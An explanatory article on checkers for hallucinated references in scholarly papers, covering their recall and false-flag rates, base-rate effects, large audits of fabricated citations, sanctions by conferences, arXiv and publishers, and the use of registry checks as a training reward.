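4. Depending on the pattern, the case goes to one of three judges, which specialise in real, ambiguous and hallucinated references.
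5. The search stops as soon as a judge accepts the reference as real.

When Li and colleagues replaced the three specialised judges with a single general one, the F1 score for ambiguous references fell from 95.8 to 20.8. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure up to 100. GPT-5.5, working alone from PDFs, labelled 152 of 245 ambiguous references as hallucinated. General-purpose chatbots seem to tend to treat missing evidence as proof of fabrication.

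The 95.8 figure probably overstates how well the judges would do on ordinary bibliographies. The researchers built the test from real references, most of which they altered to fit 11 of their 12 types. They left out the twelfth, non-academic sources. The judges sort references into the same types, so the result shows that they can apply these definitions, but references in ordinary bibliographies may be ambiguous in ways the definitions don't cover.

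Language models also introduce errors. Li and colleagues note that existing parsers occasionally invent fields, so the checker tests something the author never wrote. Neralla and colleagues found that their model could split the same reference differently between runs, which could change the search, the record it found and sometimes the verdict. The checker should therefore confirm any flag that depends on a model's parsing with a second run, and show the user the extracted fields next to the original reference.

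A lenient judge is harder to notice than a strict one. CiteTracer stops searching once it accepts a reference, so it never checks later sources that might contradict a mistaken match. It also adds each accepted reference to its store of known papers, so a fabrication that passes once could help later copies pass. Storing only records directly from a registry would prevent this.

Judges may also rely on memory. Shmatko and Esau's rules accept a reference to a very famous source, such as the Bible, without the usual match on authors and title. That is sensible for the Bible, but if a model decides what counts as famous, the verdict again depends on a model's memory. Samsonau avoids this by using only databases and fixed rules to check whether a work exists. The language model handles only tasks such as judging whether a retrieved passage supports a claim.

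## Measuring a checker's error rates

Testers measure how often a checker makes these mistakes by running it on references that people have already sorted into sound and faulty, then calculating its recall and false-flag rate. An editor can't predict from these two figures alone how many flags will be right, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of references that are fabricated.

### Five open tools

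In July 2026, Fidan Badalova and Philipp Mayr ran the five tools they compare in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and judged 33 of them problematic. That term covers more than fabrication, since some of the 33 only had a wrong author, venue or DOI. The rates below follow from their counts:

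| Tool | Problematic, flagged (of 33) | Sound, flagged (of 71) | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but flagged more than half of the sound ones. HalRef's precision was no better than the 32% expected from picking references at random, given that 33 of the 104 were problematic. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of computational linguistics conferences, so it may have misread documents in other layouts.

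HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false flags, but it searches only arXiv, DBLP and an archive of computational linguistics papers, so it would probably flag far more valid references in a medical bibliography.

The sample is too small to rank the best tools. Allowing for chance, Hallucinator's true recall could be from 73% to 95%, and its false-flag rate from 29% to 51%. The real uncertainty is greater, because 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single document, and one extraction fault can affect a whole bibliography. The test does show that all five tools flag too many sound references for anyone to act on a flag without checking it. Even HalluCiteChecker's false-flag rate is probably at least 19%.

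### Are synthetic fabrications easier to catch?

Larger tests need thousands of faulty references, and natural ones take a lot of work to find, so most testers make their own by altering real references. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes one test set of each kind, so the two can be compared.

Their generated set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 altered ones. They altered titles by replacing a technical term, paraphrasing the title or having a language model make up a new one. They also added, removed or invented authors, and changed venues, years and DOIs. The real-world set has 2,889 sound references and 467 faulty ones from manuscripts and public databases. In both sets, a reference counts as "fake" if even one field is wrong.

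Shi and colleagues tested six language models, the commercial checker GPTZero and their own system, also called CiteAudit. Their system extracts each reference's fields from a PDF and compares the reference with a store of earlier verified ones. If it is similar enough to a stored one, the system accepts it without any search, so it could confuse two works with nearly identical titles. Otherwise, the system searches the web and then scholarly sources, and it accepts the reference only if every field agrees with the evidence.

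| System | Recall, generated | Recall, real-world | False-flag rate, generated | False-flag rate, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 95.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
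| Qwen3-Next | 50.6% | 50.1% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Four of the eight systems caught far fewer natural faults than synthetic ones, while the other four did about equally well on both. Claude caught 99% of the faults in the generated set, but this means little because it also flagged nearly all the sound references there.

Shi and colleagues argue that their synthetic faults are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of synthetic and real ones. But GPTZero's false-flag rate nearly tripled on the real-world set, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 48%. Sound references in actual manuscripts are messier than entries in a bibliographic database, so a benchmark that uses database entries can greatly understate a checker's false-flag rate.

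Four of the language models flagged the same share of sound references in both sets, to within 0.04 of a percentage point. This is odd, because chance alone would normally produce differences of around one point in samples of this size. Someone should repeat the test before anybody relies on these numbers.

Natural fabrications can also be easier to catch than synthetic ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) assembles 2,526 reference entries and records which fields are wrong in each. Most of the faulty entries are synthetic. The natural fabrications usually had several wrong fields, while altered references seldom had more than one. A checker has more errors to notice in a reference to a wholly invented paper than in one to a real paper with two authors swapped. Recall measured on synthetic references may therefore be too high or too low for natural ones.

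### Why most flags can be wrong

In all of these tests, at least one reference in eight is faulty. Fabrications are much rarer in published work and preprints, and this changes what a flag is worth. The three rates combine as follows:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-flag rate)

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of the references in arXiv preprints from August 2025 were hallucinated. At that rate, 10,000 such references would include 39 hallucinated ones. A tool with Hallucinator's 88% recall and 39% false-flag rate would flag about 34 of them, along with about 3,885 of the other 9,961 references, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

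The same calculation for lower false-flag rates, with recall still at 88%, gives:

| False-flag rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 34.3 | 3,885 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 34.3 | 498 | 6.4% |
| 1% | 34.3 | 100 | 25.6% |
| 0.1% | 34.3 | 10 | 77.5% |

Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 78%, while raising recall to 100% would leave precision at 1%. As a rule of thumb, at least half the flags are correct only if the false-flag rate is no higher than prevalence times recall, which here is about 0.34%. All five open tools have false-flag rates far above that.

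Precision also falls as language models fabricate less, even if the checker stays the same. A checker with 88% recall and a 0.1% false-flag rate is right in 78% of its flags when 39 references in 10,000 are fabricated, 47% when ten are, and 8% when one is. The best recent models seldom invent works when asked for an ordinary overview, so checkers will need ever lower false-flag rates to maintain their precision.

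Prevalence varies between collections too. Zhao and colleagues estimated it at 1.91% for the social science repository SSRN and 0.21% for the biology preprint repository bioRxiv. A checker with 88% recall and a 1% false-flag rate would have a precision of 63% on SSRN and 16% on bioRxiv. Readers therefore need to know the prevalence in the test set to interpret a precision figure.

The results from HALLMARK show how far a benchmark can mislead on this point. In its main public set, 54% of the entries are faulty. Kim and colleagues had language models judge each entry from memory, and let some of them search databases as well. They consider 2% a realistic prevalence for a conference. The precision figures below follow from the recall and false-flag rates they report:

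| Checker | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 86% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

Three in five of DeepSeek-V3.2's flags were correct in the benchmark, but at a prevalence of 2%, about 38 of every 39 would be false. Database searches raised GPT-5.1's recall but did not improve its precision. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't have it, although most real works are missing from some database. With another search tool, the same tendency raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-flag rate from 12.7% to 43.1%.

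Kim and colleagues got much better results by using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model only for the uncertain ones. The combination reached 99% recall with a false-flag rate of 3.7%, which gives a precision of about 35% at 2% prevalence. They developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they present this result as an upper bound.

A language model's error rates can change without notice. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the sound entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, when Kim and colleagues repeated the run through the same outside service. In a smaller experiment, rewording the prompt shifted a model's false-flag rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of sound references to papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of those in the main set, which mostly dates from 2021 to 2023. Anyone who uses a hosted model as a checker has to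 keep measuring its error rates and should include recent papers in the test.

The ranking of checkers also depends on the definition of a hallucination. Four of the 14 fault types in HALLMARK describe a real work with wrong details. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on those four types as false accusations, the rule-based program alone did better than the combination.

### One checker, two kinds of bibliography

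*GhostCite* shows the base-rate effect most directly, because Xu and colleagues used the same checker on published papers and on references written by language models.

The published papers came from eight leading conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The checker extracted about 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers and flagged those whose titles had no match with a similarity of at least 0.90. After the researchers removed extraction errors, 2,530 flags remained. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking into them, with at least two independent checks for each reference:

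| What the reviewers found | References | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| A real work that the checker had failed to match | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| A website, code repository or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
| A work that nobody could trace | 603 | 23.8% |
| A real work with wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

Counting the last two groups as invalid, 739 of the 2,530 flags were right, a precision of 29%.

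In the other experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, all since superseded, for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models produced 331,809 references, and the checker flagged half of them. In a random sample of 400 flags, the researchers found that 392 were correct, a precision of 98%.

The checker's false-flag rate seems to have been much higher on the model-written references than on those in published papers, even though the model-written ones were in a tidy format and needed no extraction from PDFs. If 2% of all its flags on the model-written references were wrong, it flagged about 2% of the real works among them. In the published papers it flagged only 0.08% of the sound references, although that figure excludes the extraction errors that the researchers had already removed. Precision was still more than three times as high for the model-written references, because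 half of them were fabricated.

Naser's follow-up check supports this, since only eight of the 75 unmatched model-written citations were real. A "not found" result is therefore strong evidence against a reference that a model wrote from memory, but weak evidence against one in a published paper.

Xu and colleagues also tried to estimate how many invalid references the checker had missed in the published papers. They examined 400 references it had accepted and found none that were invalid. But that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.75% among the accepted references, which would mean more than 16,000 missed, compared with the 739 that the checker caught. When fabrications are this rare, a random sample has to be very large to give a useful estimate of recall.

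### The *Lancet* audit

In an audit of tens of millions of references, even a tiny false-flag rate produces thousands of false accusations. In an interview with 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*), Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, called false alarms the project's hardest technical problem.

The audit appeared as a letter in May 2026, and beSpacific reproduces much of its text. Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references in 2.5 million open-access papers, published between January 2023 and February 2026. They then narrowed these down in several steps:

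1. They kept the 97.1 million references (77%) that carried a PubMed number. Most of the others were to websites, books and reports.
2. A program retrieved the record for each number, compared it with the printed reference and flagged those that differed.
3. A filter removed flags that showed typical signs of extraction errors.
4. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed differences that looked like formatting, such as informally shortened titles.
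5. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found the work in any of them, it recorded a reference error. If not, it classed the reference as fabricated.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The share grew to one in 458 for 2025, and to one in 277 for the first weeks of 2026.

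Topaz described the system in the interview as 91% accurate, but the letter more exactly reports the figure as precision. Three reviewers independently judged 500 entries without seeing the system's classifications, and the result implies that about 91% of the references it classed as fabricated really were. Accuracy would be useless here too, since a program that flagged nothing would score 99.996%.

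If the 91% holds for the whole list, about 3,680 of the 4,046 references are fabricated and about 360 were flagged wrongly. The filters kept the false-flag rate low, at around four per million, by discarding every doubtful case, but the audit didn't measure how many fabrications they also discarded. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the missing recall figure among the study's limitations.

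The letter also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for agreement among the three reviewers, and wrongly explains it as agreement in about seven of every ten cases. Kappa measures only the agreement beyond what chance would produce. If each reviewer judged 91% of the entries to be fabricated, two of them would agree on about 84% by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean they actually agreed on about 95%.

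The first step probably causes the most missed fabrications. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the audit could find an invented reference only if the reference carried a number anyway, usually that of another paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) pointed out that few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, and suspected that matching programs at the publishers or PubMed Central had added most of them. If so, the audit mainly caught fabrications that a program had wrongly matched to a real paper, and missed those that no program had matched.

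The same reader described a 2025 materials-science article with at least nine apparently invented references, one of them credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit didn't cover this article because PubMed doesn't index the journal. The reader searched for those two names as co-authors and found more than 300 other suspicious articles.

The audit's evidence of growth is stronger than its evidence for the total. If the system missed the same share of fabrications every year, the total would be too low, but the growth rate would still be right. False flags could even make the growth look smaller than it was. If the estimated 360 false flags were spread evenly over the papers, they would come to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. The audit found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 57 in early 2026. False flags could therefore account for over a third of the 2023 figure,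 but hardly any of the 2026 figure.

Outside experts had reservations about the method. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about how the system worked. The audit can't establish who or what made up a reference. Topaz and colleagues mention language models, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible sources.

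### Estimating a total without judging single references

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of false flags by not flagging individual references. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and counted the unmatched references for each month from January 2020 to August 2025. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they subtracted that baseline level from the later shares.

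Suppose 20 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 50 have none now. The excess is 30, so about 60% of the current unmatched references are hallucinated.

The full calculation has to allow for changes in what people cite. If authors began to cite more papers from a poorly indexed journal, the unmatched share would rise without a single fabrication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, therefore fit a regression in which the chance that a reference is unmatched depends on the month and on the venue it cites:

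unmatched = constant + effect of the month + effect of the venue + error

The estimated hallucination rate for each month is that month's effect relative to November 2022. Multiplying this rate by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of hallucinated references. For August 2025, this was 8,140 in PubMed Central, 3,353 in arXiv, 767 in SSRN and 478 in bioRxiv.

The total of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a forecast. The data stop in August, and Zhao and colleagues extended an exponential growth curve to the end of the year. They also examined only a 10% sample of papers from PubMed Central, which supplies nearly two thirds of the August count.

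The method assumes that the share of unmatched references would not have changed without language models. This could be wrong if, for example, authors now cite more brand-new papers that the databases haven't yet added. To test the assumption, eight students searched by hand, without language models, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In every collection, the share they judged to be hallucinated agreed with the estimate within the margin of error. That margin is about ten percentage points either way for samples of 100, so the test would have revealed a large error but not a moderate one.

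Subtracting the baseline removes false flags on average, but it can't correct for fabrications the program missed. The matching rules are lenient. A title passes if it differs from a real one by no more than three characters, or if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one. The rules correctly accept "Phantom References" without its subtitle, but they also match one Qwen report's title to the other's. References with a real title but invented authors pass too. For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound.

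The arXiv audit offers better evidence of a cause than the *Lancet* audit does, though still indirect. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also tend to have higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.44. The timing fits too, since the steepest rise in both audits began in mid-2024.

The study also found that the fabrications are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A checker that reports a paper only after several flags would avoid many false accusations but miss most of the affected papers.

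### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits cover open-access papers in PubMed Central, but their rates differ by a factor of about 20. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. Its papers averaged 39 checked references each, so this is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 references for August 2025. The number of fabricated references they estimate for that month alone is twice the *Lancet* audit's total for more than three years.

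Most of the gap probably consists of fabrications that the *Lancet* audit never examined or later filtered out. The students' searches make it unlikely that Zhao and colleagues overestimated the number by anywhere near a factor of 20, so their figure is the better estimate of the problem's size in biomedicine, and the 4,046 is a minimum. But a journal that wants to correct its papers needs to know which references are fabricated. Only the *Lancet* audit identifies them, though about one in eleven of the references it lists is probably not fabricated.

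## Acting on a flag: further checks, human review and penalties

An editor who receives a flag can ignore it, run further checks, write to the author or reject the paper. Further checks usually come first, because a program can collect most of the extra evidence before anyone spends time on the case.

### From a lookup to a web search

Most checkers run the fastest test on every reference and save the slower ones for those still unresolved. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn describe Hallucinator, one of the five tools compared earlier, which they built and used as conference chairs. In a sample run, it looked up 2,641 references in its own copy of DBLP and matched 1,941 of them. Only 169 references reached a web search, which found another 66. OpenAlex was down that day. Such outages are common enough that Kim and colleagues designed their program to return partial results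 when a database is unavailable.

RefChecker, by Russinovich and colleagues, goes further. They count only two things as a hallucination, a work that doesn't exist and a substantial mismatch in the author list. The tool's documentation, Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, gives these steps:

1. The program searches five databases and compares the reference with what it finds.
2. Fixed rules pick out suspicious references. These include works found in none of the databases, identifiers or links that lead to another paper, and references with three or more authors of whom fewer than 60% match.
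3. A language model searches the web for a page dedicated to the work. A mention in another paper's bibliography doesn't count, which guards against citation-only records.
4. If the model thinks the work is real, the program compares the title, authors and year again, this time with the details the model found.
5. The program rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely.

The fourth step prevents the model from clearing a reference based only on its own judgment. The Copilot entry would fail at step 2 because none of its three authors match. The web search would find the real paper under other names, so the verdict should be "likely". Its wrong year alone would not have been enough, and neither would one invented name among four authors, which RefChecker would report as an ordinary error.

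RefChecker also issues warnings about small mismatches, which users have to distinguish from its hallucination verdicts. Before posting *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), its author ran RefChecker on 26 references with the hallucination check switched off and got 19 warnings, all from differences between preprints and published versions or from venue names. Treating every warning as a flag would give a false-flag rate of 73%. A similar treatment of warnings may partly explain the 51% that RefChecker scored in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

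Russinovich and colleagues ran the tool on accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences and USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed. But in 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were likely hallucinated, though this was not confirmed. Some award-winning papers had such references too. In *GhostCite*, people checked every flag and found an invalid reference in only 1.07% of papers. The two results may be compatible, because *GhostCite* covered six years, most of them before the recent rise, and used a title search that ignored authors.

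### What a person can settle

For their *Nature* investigation, Naddaf, Quill and their colleagues first followed the reference's link or DOI, then searched the web, and finally looked through the cited journal's archives. If they couldn't access the archives, they recorded the reference as impossible to check.

Stringhini and Blackburn checked 172 flags from 50 NeurIPS papers already known to contain fabrications, and upheld 107 of them (62%). The other 65 had familiar causes:

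| Cause of the false flag | References |
|---|---|
| Faulty extraction from the PDF, or a title that failed to match because of it | 32 |
| Authors who only seemed wrong, for example because Crossref returned none | 23 |
| A real work missing from every source searched | 10 |

These 65 were about 2.6% of the sound references, far below the same tool's 39% in the five-tool test. However, the tool's developers had tuned it on computer-science papers and judged the results themselves.

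When a list contains no fabricated references, every flag is a false alarm. Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools, through a checker. The checker marked seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real works with incomplete or garbled details.

### When a flag is enough

How sure an editor needs to be depends on what happens if the flag is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the reference is fabricated, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a fabrication that the editor lets through. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and not acting costs *pM*. The editor should therefore act if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

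*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The figures below are invented and measure harm in hours of people's time. After a mistaken private warning, the author spends a few minutes finding the DOI and replying. A mistaken desk rejection, in which the chairs turn a paper down without sending it to reviewers, can delay the authors by months. The figure for a miss is also higher in the second row, because a rejection would have kept out any other careless work in the paper.

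| Action | False accusation (*F*) | Miss (*M*) | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 0.25 | 5 | 5% |
| Desk rejection | 200 | 20 | 91% |

In the NeurIPS test, 62% of Hallucinator's flags were correct. That rate easily justifies warning an author, but not rejecting a paper. In the earlier arXiv example, fewer than 1% of flags were correct, which is too few to justify even a warning, because an editor who passed them all on would mostly waste authors' time.

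An unsuccessful manual search can raise the probability enough to justify rejection. Suppose a person fails to find 98% of the fabricated works and 10% of the wrongly flagged real ones. An unsuccessful search then multiplies the odds by 9.8, which takes *p* from 62% to 94%. If the person fails to find 20% of the real ones, *p* only reaches 89%, just short of the threshold. The real works that a program couldn't find tend to be obscure, so the second case is quite possible.

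Asking the author about a flagged reference is a useful test as well as a courtesy, because someone who has read an obscure report can usually produce a copy in minutes.

### How many hours a conference needs

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) received over 12,148 submissions to its 2026 conference and accepted 4,459, including papers in the companion volume *Findings*, according to the ACL (2026) proceedings. At RefChecker's price of $0.04 a paper, scanning all the submissions would cost less than $500. Most of the expense would be human review. The estimates below assume 50 references per paper and five minutes of review per flag. The higher false-flag rate comes from the NeurIPS test, and the lower one is close to the rate in *GhostCite*.

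| Papers checked | References | Hours on false flags at 2.6% | Hours on false flags at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 607,400 | 1,316 | 51 |
| Accepted papers only | 222,950 | 483 | 19 |

Reviewing correct flags would add about 170 hours across all submissions if 0.39% of the references were fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, and the checker caught 88% of the fabricated ones.

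Five minutes per flag may be too low an estimate. Even if the 16 reviewers in *GhostCite* worked only half-time during their month of checking, they spent about half an hour on each flag. At that pace, the figures in the table would be six times as high.

Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. At five minutes each, checking them would take 750 hours. The flagged references were in about 1,000 manuscripts. ICLR's chairs rejected the manuscripts in which they found hallucinated references, but declined to say how many they rejected.

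### Conferences that rejected papers

ACL took the most drastic step, rejecting over 100 accepted papers after final checks found that they cited non-existent literature. An automated system flagged suspicious references, and program chairs and senior area chairs reviewed every flag to confirm that the work didn't exist. ACL says it didn't matter whether a person or a language model had made up the reference. Its statement doesn't mention any wrongful flags or any opportunity for authors to reply before the decision. The association's executive later upheld the rejections, deciding that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

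The chairs of USENIX Security 2026 desk-rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions (1.8%) in the first cycle for citing non-existent papers. Stringhini and Blackburn, who cite this figure, don't say who verified the references or whether the authors could respond. The rules at the time were vague. In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), USENIX lists "broken references" among severe editorial problems, next to spelling errors and missing figures, and asks only in general terms that authors use AI with integrity.

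For the 2027 conference, USENIX states that AI-generated "non-existing references or incorrect authors" are academic misconduct and may lead to desk rejection or other sanctions. "Incorrect authors" could cover an author list that changed between two versions of a preprint. The call doesn't describe an appeal process, but it encourages authors to run the same open-source tools the chairs use before submitting, so they can find false flags before these can lead to a penalty.

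Stringhini and Blackburn are more open about their own decisions. They desk-rejected eight of 408 submissions to ACSAC 2025, a security conference, each with several fabricated references. They also found hallucinated references in 11 of about 300 submissions to ICWSM 2026, a social-computing conference. They checked every flag in Google Scholar. One fabricated reference credited to another programme chair was so plausible that the chair had to check their own publication list.

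### arXiv's ban

arXiv threatens authors with a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer-science section, gave hallucinated references as an example, along with leftover remarks from the chatbot, as 404 Media reported. He announced the policy on X, and Tay points out that it was not on a formal arXiv page.

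A moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, according to The Next Web. Authors can appeal, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report. Dietterich said that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). He said that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and that this restriction typically ends after three such papers.

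arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but not people whose names someone added without their consent. It would not suspend an entire collaboration of thousands either, and would leave the main sanction to the collaboration itself.

A ban harms a wrongly accused author far more than one rejected paper does, so requiring stronger evidence for a ban makes sense. But that requirement limits how many cases arXiv can pursue. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*.

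### Publishers' screening

Publishers mostly leave the decision to editors. Naddaf and Quill collected their policies on submissions:

- Springer Nature withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references.
- Sage and Taylor & Francis may turn the paper down. They may let the authors revise it instead if its conclusions hold without the faulty references and nothing points to wider misconduct.
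- Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor issues.
- Frontiers uses its own AI tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, and it acknowledges that some of these turn out to be harmless.
- IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Grounded AI's tool, which also raised false flags in the *Nature* investigation.

Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political-economy journal, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references and doesn't let the authors resubmit the work.

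By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the published papers in which the *Lancet* audit found fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch. When publishers do act, they often let authors explain. Springer Nature says it will correct a paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. The dental journal that cited a garbled version of Guillaume Cabanac's preprint corrected the reference in March. A co-author said the faulty reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion and did not affect the conclusions.

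### Does one fabricated reference discredit a paper?

After GPTZero found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, computer scientists argued about whether the default response should be retraction, correction or, in future, desk rejection (Jessica, 2026, *Machine learning research is not serious research*). A single fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejection under long-standing academic norms (Fortune, 2026).

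People who favour harsh penalties see the reference as evidence about the rest of the paper. Dietterich said that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), the biologist David Sanders asks how anyone can trust authors to scrutinise their data if they don't check their references. Stringhini and Blackburn add that replacing the reference isn't enough, because the AI-generated claim it supported stays in the text. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want such papers retracted, partly to make other authors more careful.

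Those who favour correction think the penalty should depend on what the reference was for. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, would retract a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fabricated. But 91% of the papers his team found had only one or two fabricated references, and he thinks a correction may be more proportionate if these are incidental to the findings. The economist Jim Miller compares a hallucinated reference to driving slightly over the speed limit. He thinks it is much worse to cite a real paper for something that isn't in it, because a reader is less likely to notice.

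In terms of the decision rule, the two sides disagree about how many hours a miss wastes. If letting the paper through would waste 200 hours instead of 20, because its results are probably unreliable too, the threshold for desk rejection falls from 91% to 50%, and a 62% flag would be enough without any human check. If a miss wastes one hour, the threshold is above 99%.

Supporters of harsh penalties are right that a fabricated reference shows that the authors never read the work they cited. It is much weaker evidence that their data are wrong, and neither Sanders nor Stringhini and Blackburn give figures on this. Careless referencing is also common. In the *GhostCite* survey, which had only 94 valid responses, 41.5% of researchers said they copied reference entries without checking them. Many fabricated references in one paper are a stronger reason to doubt the whole paper, provided that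 someone has confirmed each one.

Misconduct is harder to establish than carelessness. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not publishers, have to determine it. A registry check cannot establish intent. Harsh penalties can also backfire. Sholto David, who looks for manipulated images in published research, warns that if funders and rankings penalise universities for retractions, the universities may become less willing to retract bad work.

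### Making references checkable at submission

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) would rather change what authors submit. Each paper would include machine-readable details of its references, taken from the agencies that register DOIs. The conference's software would compare these details with the agencies' records, then check that the printed references resemble them. It could also count the references that have no DOI and need a manual check.

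This would remove most of the extraction errors that cause false flags. It would help least with old books, reports and other works without a DOI, which are also what checkers most often fail to find. Adoption may also be slow. A Retraction Watch reader noticed that even the *Lancet* letter about fabricated references had no DOIs in its reference list.

Spinellis doubts that such checks address the real problem. He argues that long bibliographies once showed that an author knew the literature, but now anyone can generate one in seconds. He proposes that venues ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim, and replace most related-work sections with an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search. He notes that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no references. Cutting the number of references per paper from 50 to 15 would reduce the estimated checking time for ACL from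 1,316 hours to about 395, though reviewers would also have to examine the search records.

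## Training a model on the verdict

An editor acts on a flag after a reference has been written, but a developer can use the same verdict earlier, to train a model to fabricate fewer references.

The method is reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the score a reward. With a registry check behind the reward, one training step would work like this:

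1. The model receives a request for a source and writes several answers to it.
2. A program extracts the reference from each answer and looks it up.
3. The program turns each verdict into a reward, such as 1 for a match and −1 for a conflict or "not found". An answer that declines to give a reference gets 0.
4. The algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

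Many recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for the last step. Suppose the model writes four answers to the same request. One cites a real paper, two cite invented papers and one declines. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.25. Declining scored above the average, so GRPO makes the model more likely to decline similar requests. If two answers had cited real papers and only one had cited an invented paper, the average would have been 0.25, and the update would have made declining less likely.

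### When answering pays

Let *p* be the probability that the model's reference is real, and *L* the penalty for a rejected reference. If an accepted reference earns 1 and declining earns 0, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than 0 if:

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

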